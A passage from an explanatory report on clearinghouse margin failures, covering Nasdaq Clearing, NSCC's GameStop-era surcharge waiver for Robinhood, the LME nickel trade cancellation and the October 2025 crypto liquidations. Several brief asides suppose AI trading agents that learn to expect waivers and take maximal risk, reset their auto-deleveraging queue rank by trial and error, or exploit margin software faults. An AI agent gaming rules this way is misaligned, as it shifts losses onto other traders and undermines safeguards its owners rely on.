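The investigation also covered a separate mistake. In 2015 Nasdaq Clearing failed to convert some contracts from kronor into euros when it offset them against others. As a result, on one day in November 2018 it held about €50 million too little margin, with €42 million of the shortfall from a single member. Finansinspektionen (2021) later clarified that it had not linked this error to the losses from Aas's default. The error shows that a clearinghouse's own software can fail unnoticed for years. A trader that looks for positions with low margin requirements, as an AI agent might, could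 exploit such a fault without knowing it was there.

Nasdaq Clearing raised its margin levels within days of the default, especially for bets on spreads. It later introduced limits on each member's exposure, a minimum credit score and quarterly checks on members' finances, and it stopped accepting individuals as members. The exposure limits address the weakness most directly because they can stop a position from growing too large, whereas a bigger default fund only helps to cover the losses afterwards.

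The default also led two international standard-setting bodies to start work on a paper about default auctions, including what to do when one fails. Several clearinghouses already had ways to get more bidders. Eurex requires members active in a product to bid if they can, and CME Group often invites large trading firms that are not members. ICE can use the default fund contributions of members that refuse to bid before those of members that do.

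These rules help only if enough firms can take on the position. After the default, ISDA, the derivatives trade body, argued that clearinghouses should be free to stop clearing products that too few members would help to close out. That would protect members from another loss like this one, but firms that still wanted to trade those products would have to do so without a default fund.

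## GameStop in 2021 and nickel in 2022: margin calls that were reduced or suspended

On 28 January 2021, the clearinghouse for US shares told the broker Robinhood to post another $3 billion of collateral, but dropped most of the demand four hours later. On 8 March 2022, the price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange (LME) doubled overnight, and the exchange's members would have faced margin calls of almost $20 billion. The LME stopped trading and cancelled that morning's trades, and its clearinghouse never made the calls. In both cases, the people in charge decided that enforcing the margin rules would do more harm than relaxing them.

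### A surcharge that grew faster than the risk

In January 2021, small investors who followed the shares on social media bought heavily into the video game retailer GameStop and the cinema chain AMC. Many of them used Robinhood, which cleared its trades through NSCC, the clearinghouse Knight Capital had used. At the time, share trades took two business days to settle, and Robinhood had to post margin to NSCC until they did.

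According to a June 2022 report by House Financial Services Committee staff, Robinhood received an automated notice from NSCC at about 5:11 a.m. New York time that its total deposit requirement was $3.7 billion. Robinhood had $696 million on deposit and until 10 a.m. to deposit the rest.

About $1.3 billion of the total was the volatility charge, which covers future price changes. Robinhood calculated that AMC accounted for about $850 million of this and GameStop for $250 million. The largest part, $2.2 billion, was the excess capital premium, a surcharge that applies when a member's margin exceeds its capital. Bodson (2021), then chief executive of NSCC's parent company DTCC, told Congress that NSCC adopted the premium in 2006 after a member failed. The premium was meant to discourage members from taking more risk than their capital could support.

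The SEC (2023) set out the formula when it approved later changes to the surcharge:

surcharge = (margin − capital) × (margin ÷ capital)

For a broker, "capital" meant its liquid capital above the legal minimum. Both parts of the formula rise with margin, so the surcharge rises much faster than margin does. The table below shows the surcharge for a member with $500 million of capital. The last column applies NSCC's 2023 cap, which limits the second part of the formula to 2.

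| Margin | Surcharge in 2021 | Margin plus surcharge | Surcharge with the 2023 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500m | $0 | $500m | $0 |
| $750m | $375m | $1.125bn | $375m |
| $1bn | $1bn | $2bn | $1bn |
| $1.5bn | $3bn | $4.5bn | $2bn |

When margin doubles from $750 million to $1.5 billion, the surcharge becomes eight times as large. More volatile prices can cause this increase even if the member has made no new trades. Robinhood's figures imply that it had roughly half a billion dollars in capital, which put it near the bottom of the table.

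Robinhood had prepared for about $1.4 billion of margin. It had not modelled the surcharge, although NSCC had published the formula.

### The waiver and the limits on buying

Robinhood's executives called DTCC early that morning. DTCC would not reduce the volatility charge, but soon after 8 a.m. it offered to cut the surcharge to about $876 million. Robinhood replied that even this would strain its finances. At 9:11, 19 minutes before the market opened, NSCC sent a new notice that waived the surcharge and set the total requirement at about $1.4 billion. Robinhood paid the $734 million it still owed. The committee's staff concluded that Robinhood would have defaulted without the waiver.

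NSCC waived the surcharge, a total of $9.7 billion, for all six members that owed it that morning, though only two had asked for relief. NSCC officials told the committee's staff that several members might otherwise have failed to pay at the same time. NSCC would then have had to sell off their positions in an extremely volatile market, and the other members might have had to cover the losses.

Robinhood had already decided to limit trading in GameStop and certain other volatile shares, which its customers could sell but not buy. New purchases would have increased the unsettled trades for which Robinhood had to post margin, while sales by existing holders reduced them. Robinhood also stopped approving new accounts automatically, and by the afternoon about 300,000 applications were waiting.

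The limits protected Robinhood but helped push down GameStop's share price. The value of GameStop shares in Robinhood customers' accounts fell from a peak of $2.6 billion before the limits to $1.2 billion the next day. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, but the committee's staff found that restrictions and outages at several brokers pushed prices down. The brokers under the most financial and operational strain imposed the widest restrictions. Circuit breakers also paused trading in GameStop 19 times that day, but these pauses stopped both buying and selling.

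In response, the committee's Republican staff argued in a memorandum, *The Chairwoman's Staff Report on the January 2021 Meme Stock Event* (2022), that the market's core infrastructure had remained resilient. Trades did settle, and NSCC took no loss from Robinhood, but NSCC had to waive about 60% of its demand on Robinhood to get that result.

A broker whose clients use similar AI trading agents could run into the same problem. Each client might be able to pay for its own shares. But if all the agents bought the same stock in the same week, the margin the broker owed the clearinghouse could exceed its capital, and the broker might have to stop them from buying.

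### Nickel doubles before breakfast

The LME is the world's main market for industrial metals, and its most heavily traded nickel contract is for delivery in three months. That contract traded between $27,000 and $29,000 a tonne in early March 2022, just after Russia, a major nickel producer, invaded Ukraine. The FCA later reconstructed the events that followed.

| London time | Price per tonne | Event |
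|---|---|---|
| 7 March, 1:00 a.m. | Just under $30,000 | Trading opens |
| 7 March, 6:59 p.m. | $50,300 | Electronic trading closes |
| 8 March, 4:49 a.m. | $60,000 | Staff in Hong Kong switch off the price bands |
| 8 March, 5:44 a.m. | $70,000 | |
| 8 March, 6:08 a.m. | $101,365 | Price peaks |
| 8 March, 6:33 a.m. | $80,010 | |
| 8 March, 8:15 a.m. | | LME suspends nickel trading |
| 8 March, 12:05 p.m. | | LME cancels all nickel trades made since midnight |

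Traders who had sold nickel futures lost money as the price rose. Some bought futures back to limit their losses. This pushed the price higher and increased the losses of those who had not bought back, a pattern called a short squeeze. The FCA found that the largest cause of the price swings was the interaction between trading on the LME and very large positions held mostly in private, over-the-counter contracts. The LME could not see those positions at the time.

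Margin calls rose with the price. The Court of Appeal's *Elliott Associates LP & Anor v The London Metal Exchange & Anor* (2024) records that LME Clear, the exchange's clearinghouse, called for about $7.05 billion during 7 March, almost three times the record it had set one trading day earlier. Three clearing members paid late, and one still owed money at the end of the day.

At 7:24 the next morning, LME Clear's head of market risk sent colleagues an estimate that, at a price of about $80,000, members would have to pay another $19.75 billion by 9:00 and at least five were likely to default. The LME's chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, thought four more were at risk. He knew of only one default by an LME member since 2010.

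Several defaults at once could have pushed the price even higher. LME Clear would have taken over the defaulters' positions, many of them bets on a lower price, and would have had to buy nickel futures to close those bets. Those purchases would have raised the price, increased margin calls on other short sellers and perhaps caused more defaults. Adrian Farnham, LME Clear's chief executive, described this in evidence as a "death spiral".

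### Four ways to deal with the morning's trades

Executives from the exchange and the clearinghouse met at 9:00 to decide what to do about the trades already made that morning.

| Option | Why they rejected or chose it |
|---|---|
| Keep the trades and set margin at that morning's prices | A call for $19.75 billion and probably several defaults |
| Keep the trades and set margin at the previous day's closing price | LME Clear might hold too little collateral |
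| Keep the trades but change their prices | Traders might never have agreed to the new prices |
| Cancel the trades | Chosen |

A second estimate assumed that the trades stood but that LME Clear based margin on the closing price of 7 March. Members would then owe only $570 million more, so the choice of price accounted for about $19 billion of the feared margin call. Cancelling the trades made the older price easier to justify, because the higher prices no longer belonged to any valid trades.

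But cancelling the trades did not remove the large short positions that traders had built up before 8 March. If nickel really had been worth $80,000 a tonne, LME Clear would have been badly short of collateral on those positions. Chamberlain and Farnham were betting that the morning's prices were meaningless. This was reasonable, since Chamberlain could find no news to explain the overnight jump, but nobody could test it until trading resumed on 16 March.

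### What the courts and the regulator decided

The LME cancelled about $12 billion of trades. The hedge fund Elliott Associates said it lost $456 million in profits, and the trading firm Jane Street said it lost about $15 million, according to the High Court's *Elliott Associates and Jane Street Global Trading v The London Metal Exchange* (2023). Elliott had bought options in 2021 because it expected nickel to rise, and it used them to sell at the high prices of 8 March.

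Both firms sued. The LME's rules allowed it to cancel trades when it considered this "appropriate", and both sides accepted that the law limited this power to exceptional cases. Elliott argued that the LME had no power to cancel these trades, gave Elliott no chance to object, and failed to investigate why the price had moved. A UK exchange usually owes damages for its regulatory decisions only if it acted in bad faith or breached human rights law, so Elliott also claimed that the LME had violated Elliott's right to property.

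The High Court ruled for the LME on every ground in November 2023. The Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024, and one of its judges called the price rise "a once in a generation event", as Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit* reports. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in January 2025. Three other groups of traders then dropped their claims, according to the London Metal Exchange's *Judicial review*.

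The result is the opposite of the HanMag case, in which the winners kept their profits even though an obvious error had produced them. The exchange's powers explain much of the difference. Everyone who traded on the LME had agreed to rules that let it cancel trades, while HanMag's trustee had to ask a court to undo trades that had already settled. Elliott's trades were also at an earlier stage, since the LME's systems had not finished matching them and so the clearinghouse had not yet become the buyer or seller.

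The FCA instead examined how the market had reached that point. In March 2025 it fined the LME £9.2 million, after a 30% discount for settling early. The fine was the FCA's first enforcement action against a UK exchange of this kind.

The LME's price bands automatically rejected orders too far from the current price. LME staff treated them mainly as protection against typing errors and "rogue" algorithms. When traders called to say their orders were genuine, staff widened the bands or switched them off. The Hong Kong team did this at 4:49 a.m. on 8 March, and over the next 79 minutes the nickel price rose from $60,000 to more than $101,000. The team did not tell senior managers, who found out about a day later.

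Switching off the bands also removed the protection against faulty programs. The FCA noted that a rogue algorithm could push the price past its limits within seconds, too fast for staff to react. Checking whether an order is genuine would do little to stop an AI trading agent with a bad objective, because the order wouldn't be a mistake. A limit on how fast the price can move would apply whether or not the order was a mistake.

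### How margin can drive prices further

Margin calls can start a price spiral even if nobody defaults. When prices fall, traders lose money and the clearinghouse raises margin because the market has become riskier. Some traders have to sell to raise cash, which pushes prices down further. In a rising market, short sellers have to buy, and the same process pushes prices up.

The economists Brunnermeier and Pedersen explained the theory in *Market liquidity and funding liquidity* (2009). Markets depend on traders who buy when others want to sell, and those traders need money for margin. If they lose money, they can buy less, so each sale moves the price further. Larger price moves lead to higher margin, which further reduces how much the traders can buy. Brunnermeier and Pedersen call this a margin spiral. It gets worse if the traders already hold large positions, because each price move also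 adds to their losses. The paper gives the example of margins rising in the days after the stock market crash of October 1987.

They found that margin has this effect only under certain conditions. In their model, if the people setting margin know that a price is temporarily too low, they can expect it to recover and have less reason to ask for more collateral. If they cannot tell a temporary shortage of buyers from a real change in value, they see only a riskier market and raise margin. The LME's managers had this difficulty. They thought the war explained the rise on 7 March, and Chamberlain did not decide that the market had become disorderly until about 5:50 the next morning.

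Suppose a group of traders holds $1 billion of futures and has $80 million of collateral. Margin is 5%, so they need $50 million and have $30 million to spare. The price then falls 2%, and they lose $20 million. If margin stays at 5%, their remaining $60 million is enough and nobody has to sell.

Now suppose the clearinghouse responds to the fall by raising margin to 8%. The $60 million supports a position of only $750 million, so the traders must sell $230 million of futures. Assume that every $100 million of sales lowers the price by 0.5%.

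| Round | Collateral left | Position it supports | Forced sales | Further fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60.0m | $750m | $230m | 1.15% |
| 2 | $51.4m | $642m | $99m | 0.50% |
| 3 | $48.2m | $602m | $37m | 0.18% |

Later rounds add about 0.1%. The higher margin has turned a 2% fall into one of nearly 4% without any new information about the futures. In a market where sales moved the price more, each round could be larger than the last, and the spiral would stop only when new buyers arrived or the traders had nothing left to sell.

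### Smoother margin and its cost

European law requires clearinghouses to consider these effects when they change margin. Besides the 25% buffer mentioned earlier, the European Commission's technical rules offer two options that keep a long calm period from pulling margin down too far. A clearinghouse can give periods of market stress at least a 25% weight in the data it uses to calculate margin, or it can set a floor so that margin never drops below the level implied by ten years of price volatility.

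These tools can reduce margin increases, but only by a limited amount. In the example, a 25% buffer would have raised the starting margin from 5% to 6.25%. The clearinghouse could have released the buffer as the calculated margin rose to 6.25%, but members would still have had to cover the rest of the increase to 8%.

A margin floor works only if traders keep some collateral in reserve. Had margin been 8% from the start, the traders' $80 million would have been just enough for their $1 billion position, and the same 2% fall would still have forced them to sell $230 million. A floor would have helped if it had led them to hold a smaller position. An AI trading agent rewarded for its return on collateral might keep no reserve unless its owner required it to.

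The tools also apply only to initial margin. Most of the $19.75 billion in margin calls that LME members faced probably covered losses the price rise had already caused. A clearinghouse cannot spread those payments over several weeks without lending money to the losing traders, because it owes the gains to the winners.

The main argument against lowering margin in a crisis is that it shifts risk to someone else. If the clearinghouse in the example had kept margin at 5% when its model called for 8%, it would have held $49 million against a $980 million position instead of $78 million. In a severe default, the other members might have had to cover the missing $29 million. Low margin proved expensive for Nasdaq Clearing's members in 2018. Charging higher margin in calm periods avoids this problem, but it makes hedging more expensive every day to prevent a spiral that may happen once in a decade.

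The safest compromise is to accept higher margin in normal times, especially on concentrated positions. Raising margin after prices have moved protects the clearinghouse but strains everyone else at the worst time. If the clearinghouse waives margin to protect the market, its members bear the risk.

### When people can override the rule

NSCC's surcharge was supposed to give members an incentive to hold enough capital, but NSCC often waived it when markets were volatile, which weakened that incentive. The House committee's staff found 307 surcharges between January 2019 and mid-February 2021. NSCC applied 78% of them in full, but this count makes the rule look stricter than the dollar amounts do. The broker Instinet's daily surcharges over the period added up to $67 billion, and NSCC applied only about a quarter of that amount.

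According to the SEC, NSCC calculated $51.3 billion of surcharges between June 2020 and the end of 2021, then cut that total by $38.8 billion, or about 76%, through waivers and reductions. A member could reasonably conclude that NSCC would enforce small surcharges and forgive the largest ones. NSCC officials told the committee's staff that at least one member accepted the risk of a surcharge because it thought the amount would be manageable or expected a waiver. On the morning of 28 January 2021, a Robinhood executive told colleagues that the firm was too big for NSCC to shut down. He later said he had been trying to reassure them.

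If clearinghouses usually waived the largest surcharges in its training data, an AI trading agent could learn to expect waivers without anyone telling it to look for them. It would then have no reason to avoid those surcharges, and might take the most risk in the conditions they were designed for.

In 2022 NSCC proposed to give up its power to waive the surcharge. Robinhood and another broker, Apex Clearing, objected that NSCC had not explained what would happen to a member that could not pay. NSCC revised the proposal, and the SEC approved it in February 2023. NSCC can now waive the surcharge only in "exigent circumstances", such as extreme market conditions. A sufficiently senior officer must approve the waiver, and NSCC must record the reasons in a report that the member can request. Robinhood's executives said they never received a detailed explanation in 2021.

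The new formula should also reduce the need for waivers. NSCC estimated that the formula would have cut the number of surcharges between June 2020 and the end of 2021 by 65%. But Robinhood, with a volatility charge of $1.3 billion and capital of about $500 million, would still have faced a capped surcharge of as much as $1.6 billion. NSCC expects that it would have had to waive the surcharge that week even under the new formula, and it still decides for itself which circumstances count as exigent.

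Robinhood and Apex also asked for time to raise money before paying the surcharge. The SEC refused because NSCC would have to guarantee the member's trades while it waited for the money. That is a good reason for strict deadlines, but they also force NSCC to choose between a waiver and a default when a member runs out of time.

The LME's power to cancel trades creates uncertainty for winners as well as losers. After the High Court's ruling, Elliott complained of "an absence of trade certainty prior to settlement" (Tobin and Desai, 2023, *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*). Firms that sell during a sharp price rise help to slow it, but they may stay away if they expect the exchange to cancel their profitable trades, and the price may then rise further.

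Cancelling trades can take the profit away from a trader who caused the damage, even if no one has defaulted. But it can also affect other traders, as when the LME cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, whatever the trader's part in the price rise.

Unpredictability also provides some defence, because a trader that knows exactly when an exchange will suspend trading or waive margin can plan around it. It is probably best to publish who can make an exception and on what grounds, require a written explanation afterwards, and leave the decision itself to people. NSCC's 2023 rule comes close to this.

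Human judgement is also slow. Chamberlain concluded at about 5:50 a.m. that the nickel market was disorderly, but trading continued for almost another two and a half hours. An AI agent could do a lot of damage in that time, so discretion is useful only if automatic limits keep the market stable while people decide. Many crypto exchanges leave the decision to software, which closes a trader's positions as soon as the collateral runs low.

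## The crypto liquidations of October 2025: margin enforced by machine

On 10 October 2025, President Trump said he would impose an additional 100% tariff on China, and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. Software at crypto exchanges closed at least $19 billion of traders' positions without making any margin calls. When the losing traders' collateral ran out, the software closed profitable traders' positions too.

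In October 2025 the margin system ran as fast as the traders, whereas at HanMag and Knight only the trading ran at machine speed. The exchange Hyperliquid reported that it had no unpaid debts afterward. Binance, the largest crypto exchange, compensated customers because it had valued some of their collateral at the collapsing prices on its own exchange.

### Software in place of the margin call

Most of the closed positions were in perpetual futures, which have no end date. Regular payments between buyers and sellers keep the contract's price close to that of the cryptocurrency it tracks. Centralised exchanges handled about $58.5 trillion of these contracts in 2024, more than three times their volume of ordinary crypto trading, according to *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues, 2026).

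A crypto exchange usually clears its own trades and deals directly with each trader, so no clearing member checks the trader's finances or is liable for the trader's debts. The exchange continuously revalues every account at the mark price, its own estimate of a fair price. If an account falls below a threshold called the maintenance margin, software starts to close its positions. Gibson Dunn's *Perpetual Contracts* calls this auto-liquidation and explains that it replaces the margin call.

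*Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives an example of how liquidation can fail. A trader deposits $1,000 and buys $10,000 of perpetuals, or 100 contracts at $100 each. A 10% fall would use up the deposit, so the exchange begins to sell after a 9% fall, at $91. If the price drops straight to $88, the trader has lost $1,200 and owes $200. No clearing member has to pay that debt, and the account may be anonymous and its owner may never return.

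Binance covers such debts from an insurance fund. Hyperliquid, which records its trades on a public blockchain, has a vault that uses outside depositors' money to take over troubled positions. According to OtterSec's *Auto reverse-engineering the Hyperliquid risk engine, with some agentic help*, the vault does this when an account falls below two-thirds of its maintenance margin.

Auto-deleveraging is the last step. The exchange picks a trader who has profited from the fall, for example one who sold 100 contracts at $100, and closes that position against the losing trader's. If it closes them at $90, the loser's $1,000 deposit exactly covers the loss. The winner receives $1,000 instead of the $1,200 available at the market price, and no longer has a position.

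| Step | Clearinghouse | Crypto exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Valuing positions | Once or twice a day, plus extra calls | Continuously |
| Guaranteeing a client's debts | Clearing member | Nobody |
| Responding to low collateral | Margin call with a deadline | Automatic sale at a set threshold |
| Closing out a failed trader | Hedges and an auction, often over days | Orders sent straight to the market |
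| Covering a shortfall | Clearinghouse's capital, then the default fund | Insurance fund or backstop vault |
| Last resort | Cash calls, cuts to gains, contract tear-up | Auto-deleveraging |

Auto-deleveraging both cuts gains and tears up contracts, and a crypto exchange has no members it can ask for cash first. Chitra and colleagues add that the exchange's customers can withdraw money at any hour, so a delay in deciding who bears a loss could start a run. A published rule that takes effect immediately avoids that delay.

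Speed also lets an exchange ask for much less collateral. Suppose a cryptocurrency's daily volatility is 3%. With a two-day close-out period, the simple margin formula gives:

0.03 × 2.33 × √2 ≈ 9.9% of the position

If the exchange assumes it can close the position in ten minutes, the result is:

0.03 × 2.33 × √(10 ÷ 1,440) ≈ 0.6% of the position

A trader can hold about ten times the collateral under the first figure and about 170 times under the second. Chitra reports that crypto exchanges offer positions of up to 125 times the collateral, compared with about 10 to 15 times for index futures at CME. The exchanges have therefore used much of the safety gained from speed to offer higher leverage. This works only if someone is willing to buy within those ten minutes.

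### The hour after the tariff announcement

Bitcoin had reached a record high days earlier. It fell more than 12% after the tariff announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tariffs Upend Crypto Market, Trigger Record Liquidations* (2025). Deep News' *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* (2025) reproduces the chronology that Binance published three days later. The table combines this chronology with researchers' reconstruction of events at Hyperliquid.

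| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:50 | Heavy selling begins |
| 21:16 to 21:27 | Hyperliquid liquidates $2.1 billion of positions and repeatedly uses auto-deleveraging |
| After 21:18 | Parts of Binance's platform briefly fail |
| 21:20 to 21:21 | Prices on Binance reach their lowest point |
| 21:36 to 22:16 | Three assets used as collateral trade far below their usual value on Binance |

Auto-deleveraging at Hyperliquid was meant to be a rare last resort. On 10 October the exchange closed winning positions in 34,983 separate trades, involving 19,337 accounts. Researchers count between 16 and more than 40 rounds, depending on how they group the trades. The software needed no decision from co-founder Jeff Yan. Weiss and Schwartz (2026) report in *How a Harvard grad helped make Hyperliquid the biggest new player* that an alarm woke him at about 5 a.m. his time.

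Across all exchanges, an estimated 1.62 million accounts had positions liquidated, and 87% of those positions were bets on rising prices, according to insights4vc's *Inside the $19B Flash Crash*. Binance's insurance fund paid out about $188 million.

The $19 billion total measures the size of the positions, not the traders' losses, which must have been much smaller because most of the exposure was borrowed. The total is also probably too low. Proof of Talk reports that the Financial Stability Institute, part of the BIS, called it a lower bound because exchanges limit how many liquidations they report each second. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) notes that Binance has stopped publishing records of individual liquidations, so outsiders can't easily check the total.

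Comparisons between exchanges are even less reliable. insights4vc puts forced closures at Hyperliquid above $10 billion, the most of any exchange. But according to *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026), all the contracts open there were worth about $9.8 billion before the crash and $6.1 billion a few hours later. The $10 billion may include positions that traders reopened and lost again, or count both sides of some trades. Hyperliquid may also rank first partly because its records are public.

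*Slippage-at-Risk* shows that the market could absorb little selling. Its data cover 184 contracts at Hyperliquid over 26 days, including the day of the crash. The median contract had $8.4 million in open positions but only $420,000 in offers to buy within 1% of the current price. Forced sales of about 5% of the open positions would have used up those offers. The offers also came from few traders, the equivalent of about five for the typical contract.

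Many of those traders left during the crash. Binance later said that market makers had withdrawn automatically as prices swung, according to MEXC's *Binance Reveals Truth Behind October 10 Crypto Flash Crash* (2026). Some sales on Binance's spot market, where people trade the coins themselves, were filled by forgotten buy orders from as far back as 2019. One-cent stub quotes did the same damage to US shares in May 2010. Binance said its futures were better protected because the mark price filters out such trades.

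The forced sales triggered more forced sales, as in the margin spirals described earlier, but they may not have been enough to keep the fall going by themselves. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) uses records of individual trades and describes the chain reaction as "subcritical", meaning each liquidation set off less than one further liquidation on average. Ordinary selling after the tariff news must then have caused much of the fall, though the liquidations made it worse.

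### When one exchange sets the price of collateral

The failure at Binance began with three assets that customers could post as margin. USDe is a token designed to stay at $1. WBETH and BNSOL represent holdings of the cryptocurrencies ether and solana that earn a return. Binance valued all three largely by their prices on its own spot market.

When buyers disappeared there, the valuations collapsed. Galaxy's *Crypto's Most Violent Flash Crash Yet* reports that USDe fell to about $0.65 and that WBETH lost 80% of its usual value in less than two minutes. BNSOL fell by the same percentage over the next seven minutes. Yet Ethena, the organisation behind USDe, was still exchanging USDe for $1 per token, according to Forward Guidance.

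Suppose a trader posts 100,000 USDe and buys $500,000 of bitcoin perpetuals. Bitcoin falls 12%, so the trader loses $60,000, and the position is now worth $440,000. Assume the exchange liquidates the position when the collateral, minus losses, is worth less than 2% of the position, or $8,800.

| Price of USDe | Value of collateral | Left after the bitcoin loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $100,000 | $40,000 | Trader keeps the position |
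| $0.65 | $65,000 | $5,000 | Exchange liquidates |

At a USDe price of $0.65, the exchange sells the position and may also sell the USDe. If it sells the USDe on the same market that sets the valuation, the price falls further and the next trader's collateral loses value. Many accounts also used one pool of collateral for all their positions, so a bad price for one token could cause the exchange to liquidate an entire account.

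A haircut would have helped only if it had been as large as 35% for USDe and 80% for WBETH. The better protection is to use prices from several markets and check them against what the issuer will pay for the token. Days before the crash, Binance had announced that it would stop using its own spot prices for WBETH and BNSOL, but the change had not yet taken effect.

Binance denied that the three assets caused the crash, and the timing supports its denial, because the market reached its low about 15 minutes before the worst mispricing began. In January 2026, Binance added that about 75% of liquidations came before the faulty valuations, according to Cryptonewz (2026). That clears Binance of starting the fall, but by its own figure about a quarter of the liquidations came during or after the period when its valuations were wrong.

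Binance paid about $283 million within 24 hours to customers who had lost positions because of the three assets. The Block reports that each payment equalled the difference between the asset's price at midnight and its price at liquidation. People who had bought the assets cheaply kept their profits. Binance therefore paid for the mistake with its own money, whereas the LME cancelled trades, which erased the winners' gains.

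Two days after acknowledging the technical problems, Binance promised another $300 million for customers whose positions had been liquidated and $100 million in cheap loans for institutions (Bloomberg, *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff*, 2025).

Binance also now values WBETH and BNSOL at the rate at which holders can convert them into the underlying cryptocurrency (Oramas, 2025, *Binance Pays $283M to Users After Temporary Depeg*). MEXC's *Binance $283 Million Compensation After USDe, WBETH Depeg* adds that Binance included redemption prices and "soft floors" in its price indices. These measures would have prevented most of the damage in October, but if a token's issuer really fails, a floor will make worthless collateral look sound, and the exchange will liquidate too late.

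### Whose profits auto-deleveraging takes

Chitra estimates that well over 95% of trading in perpetuals takes place on exchanges that use roughly the same method to choose which profitable traders' positions to close. They rank these traders by percentage profit multiplied by leverage, which is the size of a trader's position divided by the money in the account. They then close positions in order from the top of the ranking until they have closed enough.

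Chitra, who works at the crypto risk firm Gauntlet, argues that this queue is unfair because it can wipe out one trader's position and leave an almost identical trader untouched. He prefers a pro-rata rule, under which every winner gives up the same share of profit. Two smaller exchanges, Drift and Paradex, already use one.

He also proves that no rule can fully protect an exchange's solvency, its future revenue and fairness to traders at once. Closing the biggest winners' positions restores solvency quickly but drives away customers who pay a lot in fees. Losing traders may also take more risk if they know winners will cover their debts.

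At Hyperliquid, Chitra estimates that losing accounts were about $100 million short in total. He finds that the exchange took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more from the winners than it needed to. In the first version of his paper, he suggested an excess of about $650 million, which Protos covered in *Outdated algorithm caused $650M excess losses on Hyperliquid, report*. He revised the figure after critics pointed out that auto-deleveraging takes traders' profits but not their deposits. Chitra and colleagues calculate that a better algorithm could have cut the excess to about $3 million.

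Even the lower estimate depends on what would have happened to prices without auto-deleveraging. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (Campbell, Hey and colleagues, 2026) points out that closing a position at a fair market price takes no money from anyone. It cites an analysis of Hyperliquid's records which found that the exchange often closed traders' short positions near the day's lowest prices. Many of those traders did better than if they had kept their positions.

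Yan makes the same point in Hyperliquid's defence. But the traders profited because prices recovered, and nobody knew at the time that they would. Results also varied widely between traders because prices changed from one round to the next.

Campbell and colleagues would rank traders by leverage alone and cut positions in the riskiest accounts step by step until those accounts have equal leverage. Suppose three traders have equal percentage profits and $1 million each in their accounts, and the exchange must close $6 million of positions.

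| Trader | Position before | After the usual queue | After equalising leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10m | $4m | $5m |
| B | $6m | $6m | $5m |
| C | $2m | $2m | $2m |

The queue leaves trader B with six times as much exposure as money. The alternative leaves nobody above five times, so the exchange is safer if prices move again. That matters a lot because Hyperliquid needed so many rounds.

The leverage rule is also harder to manipulate. Under the usual formula, a trader can close a winning position and immediately reopen it, which resets the recorded profit to zero and moves the trader down the queue. An AI trading agent could find this trick by trial and error.

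Hedged traders have the strongest complaint. Suppose a firm owns $1 million of ether and sells $1 million of ether perpetuals as a hedge. When ether falls 12%, the gain on the perpetuals cancels the loss on the coins. If the exchange then closes the perpetuals, the firm owns $880,000 of unprotected ether, and another 10% fall costs it $88,000. The exchange cannot know about coins the firm keeps elsewhere.

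A simple leverage calculation can overstate risk when both halves of a hedge are in the same account. Someone with $5 million of bets on one coin rising and $5 million on a similar coin falling may have little at risk, but the calculation counts $10 million of exposure. Campbell and colleagues propose a measure that gives credit for such hedges. The default at Nasdaq Clearing shows the danger of giving too much credit for them.

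An automated trader would also have to detect that its hedge was gone. An AI agent that assumes its positions change only when it trades could keep acting on a wrong estimate of its own risk, much as Knight's router did.

### Solvent without outside money

Hyperliquid maintains that its system worked. According to bitbank's *Hyperliquidの創設者、今回の市場変動で不良債権が発生しなかったと発表*, Yan said that the exchange had stayed online throughout and had no bad debts, and that this was its first use of auto-deleveraging on shared-collateral accounts in about two years. It did this with a staff of 11 and without a rescue like Knight's.

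The exchange can also fairly claim that the losses stayed with people in the market. Hyperliquid's *Auto-deleveraging* guarantees that a customer with no open position never pays for someone else's default. The towns and utilities that covered a power trader's losses at Nasdaq Clearing had no such guarantee.

But solvency alone is weak evidence of good design. Every losing contract has a matching winning one, so an exchange that can close winners' positions at a price it chooses can almost always balance its books. A more useful measure is how much the exchange takes from the winning traders when it does this.

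A clearinghouse usually loses some of its own capital early in the default waterfall, but Hyperliquid's vault, which is meant to absorb losses before auto-deleveraging begins, reportedly earned more than $40 million during the crash (The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy*). The vault's depositors could have lost money, but a backstop that profits while the exchange closes traders' winning positions gives the exchange less reason to avoid the next crash.

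### What faster margin can and cannot do

Machine-speed margin is much better than next-day margin at limiting unpaid debts. HanMag's margin was due the following afternoon, but its losses used up its capital in about a minute. An exchange that revalued the account continuously could have started closing it before the losses grew to twice the firm's capital, and could do the same with an AI agent's account.

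The same speed can be bad for market prices. The software sells because an account is short of collateral, whether or not anyone wants to buy. The E-mini's five-second pause in 2010 gave buyers time to return, but crypto has no circuit breaker that stops trading on every exchange. If a faulty agent pushed prices down, automatic liquidation would add to the selling by closing other people's positions.

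Nobody had time to question the prices, either. In the earlier cases, NSCC waived most of Robinhood's surcharge after a few phone calls, and the LME's managers decided that nickel's price was meaningless. On 10 October a person could have checked that Ethena was still paying $1 for USDe, but the liquidation rule did not include that check. Human judgement was used only afterwards, when Binance chose which customers to compensate, and that did not help people who had sold at distorted prices elsewhere.

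A margin rule that gives traders seconds to add collateral is also hard to defend if their payments take minutes. Binance said that its trading systems ran normally while transfers between customers' accounts were delayed, so some people could not add collateral in time.

The best design would keep continuous valuation but sell positions in stages, pause when buyers disappear, and use prices from several markets. These changes would require more collateral because each position would take longer to close, but that is a reasonable trade-off for avoiding forced sales into a market with few buyers.

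### Changes in 2026, and clearing without brokers

Binance has moved partly in this direction. AMBCrypto reports that the exchange has tightened its limits on abnormal prices, made more use of other exchanges' prices and improved its circuit breakers. Bloomberg's *Binance Tightens Market Making Rules In Wake of Crash Criticism* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Binance also banned market makers from sharing revenue with the crypto projects whose tokens they trade.

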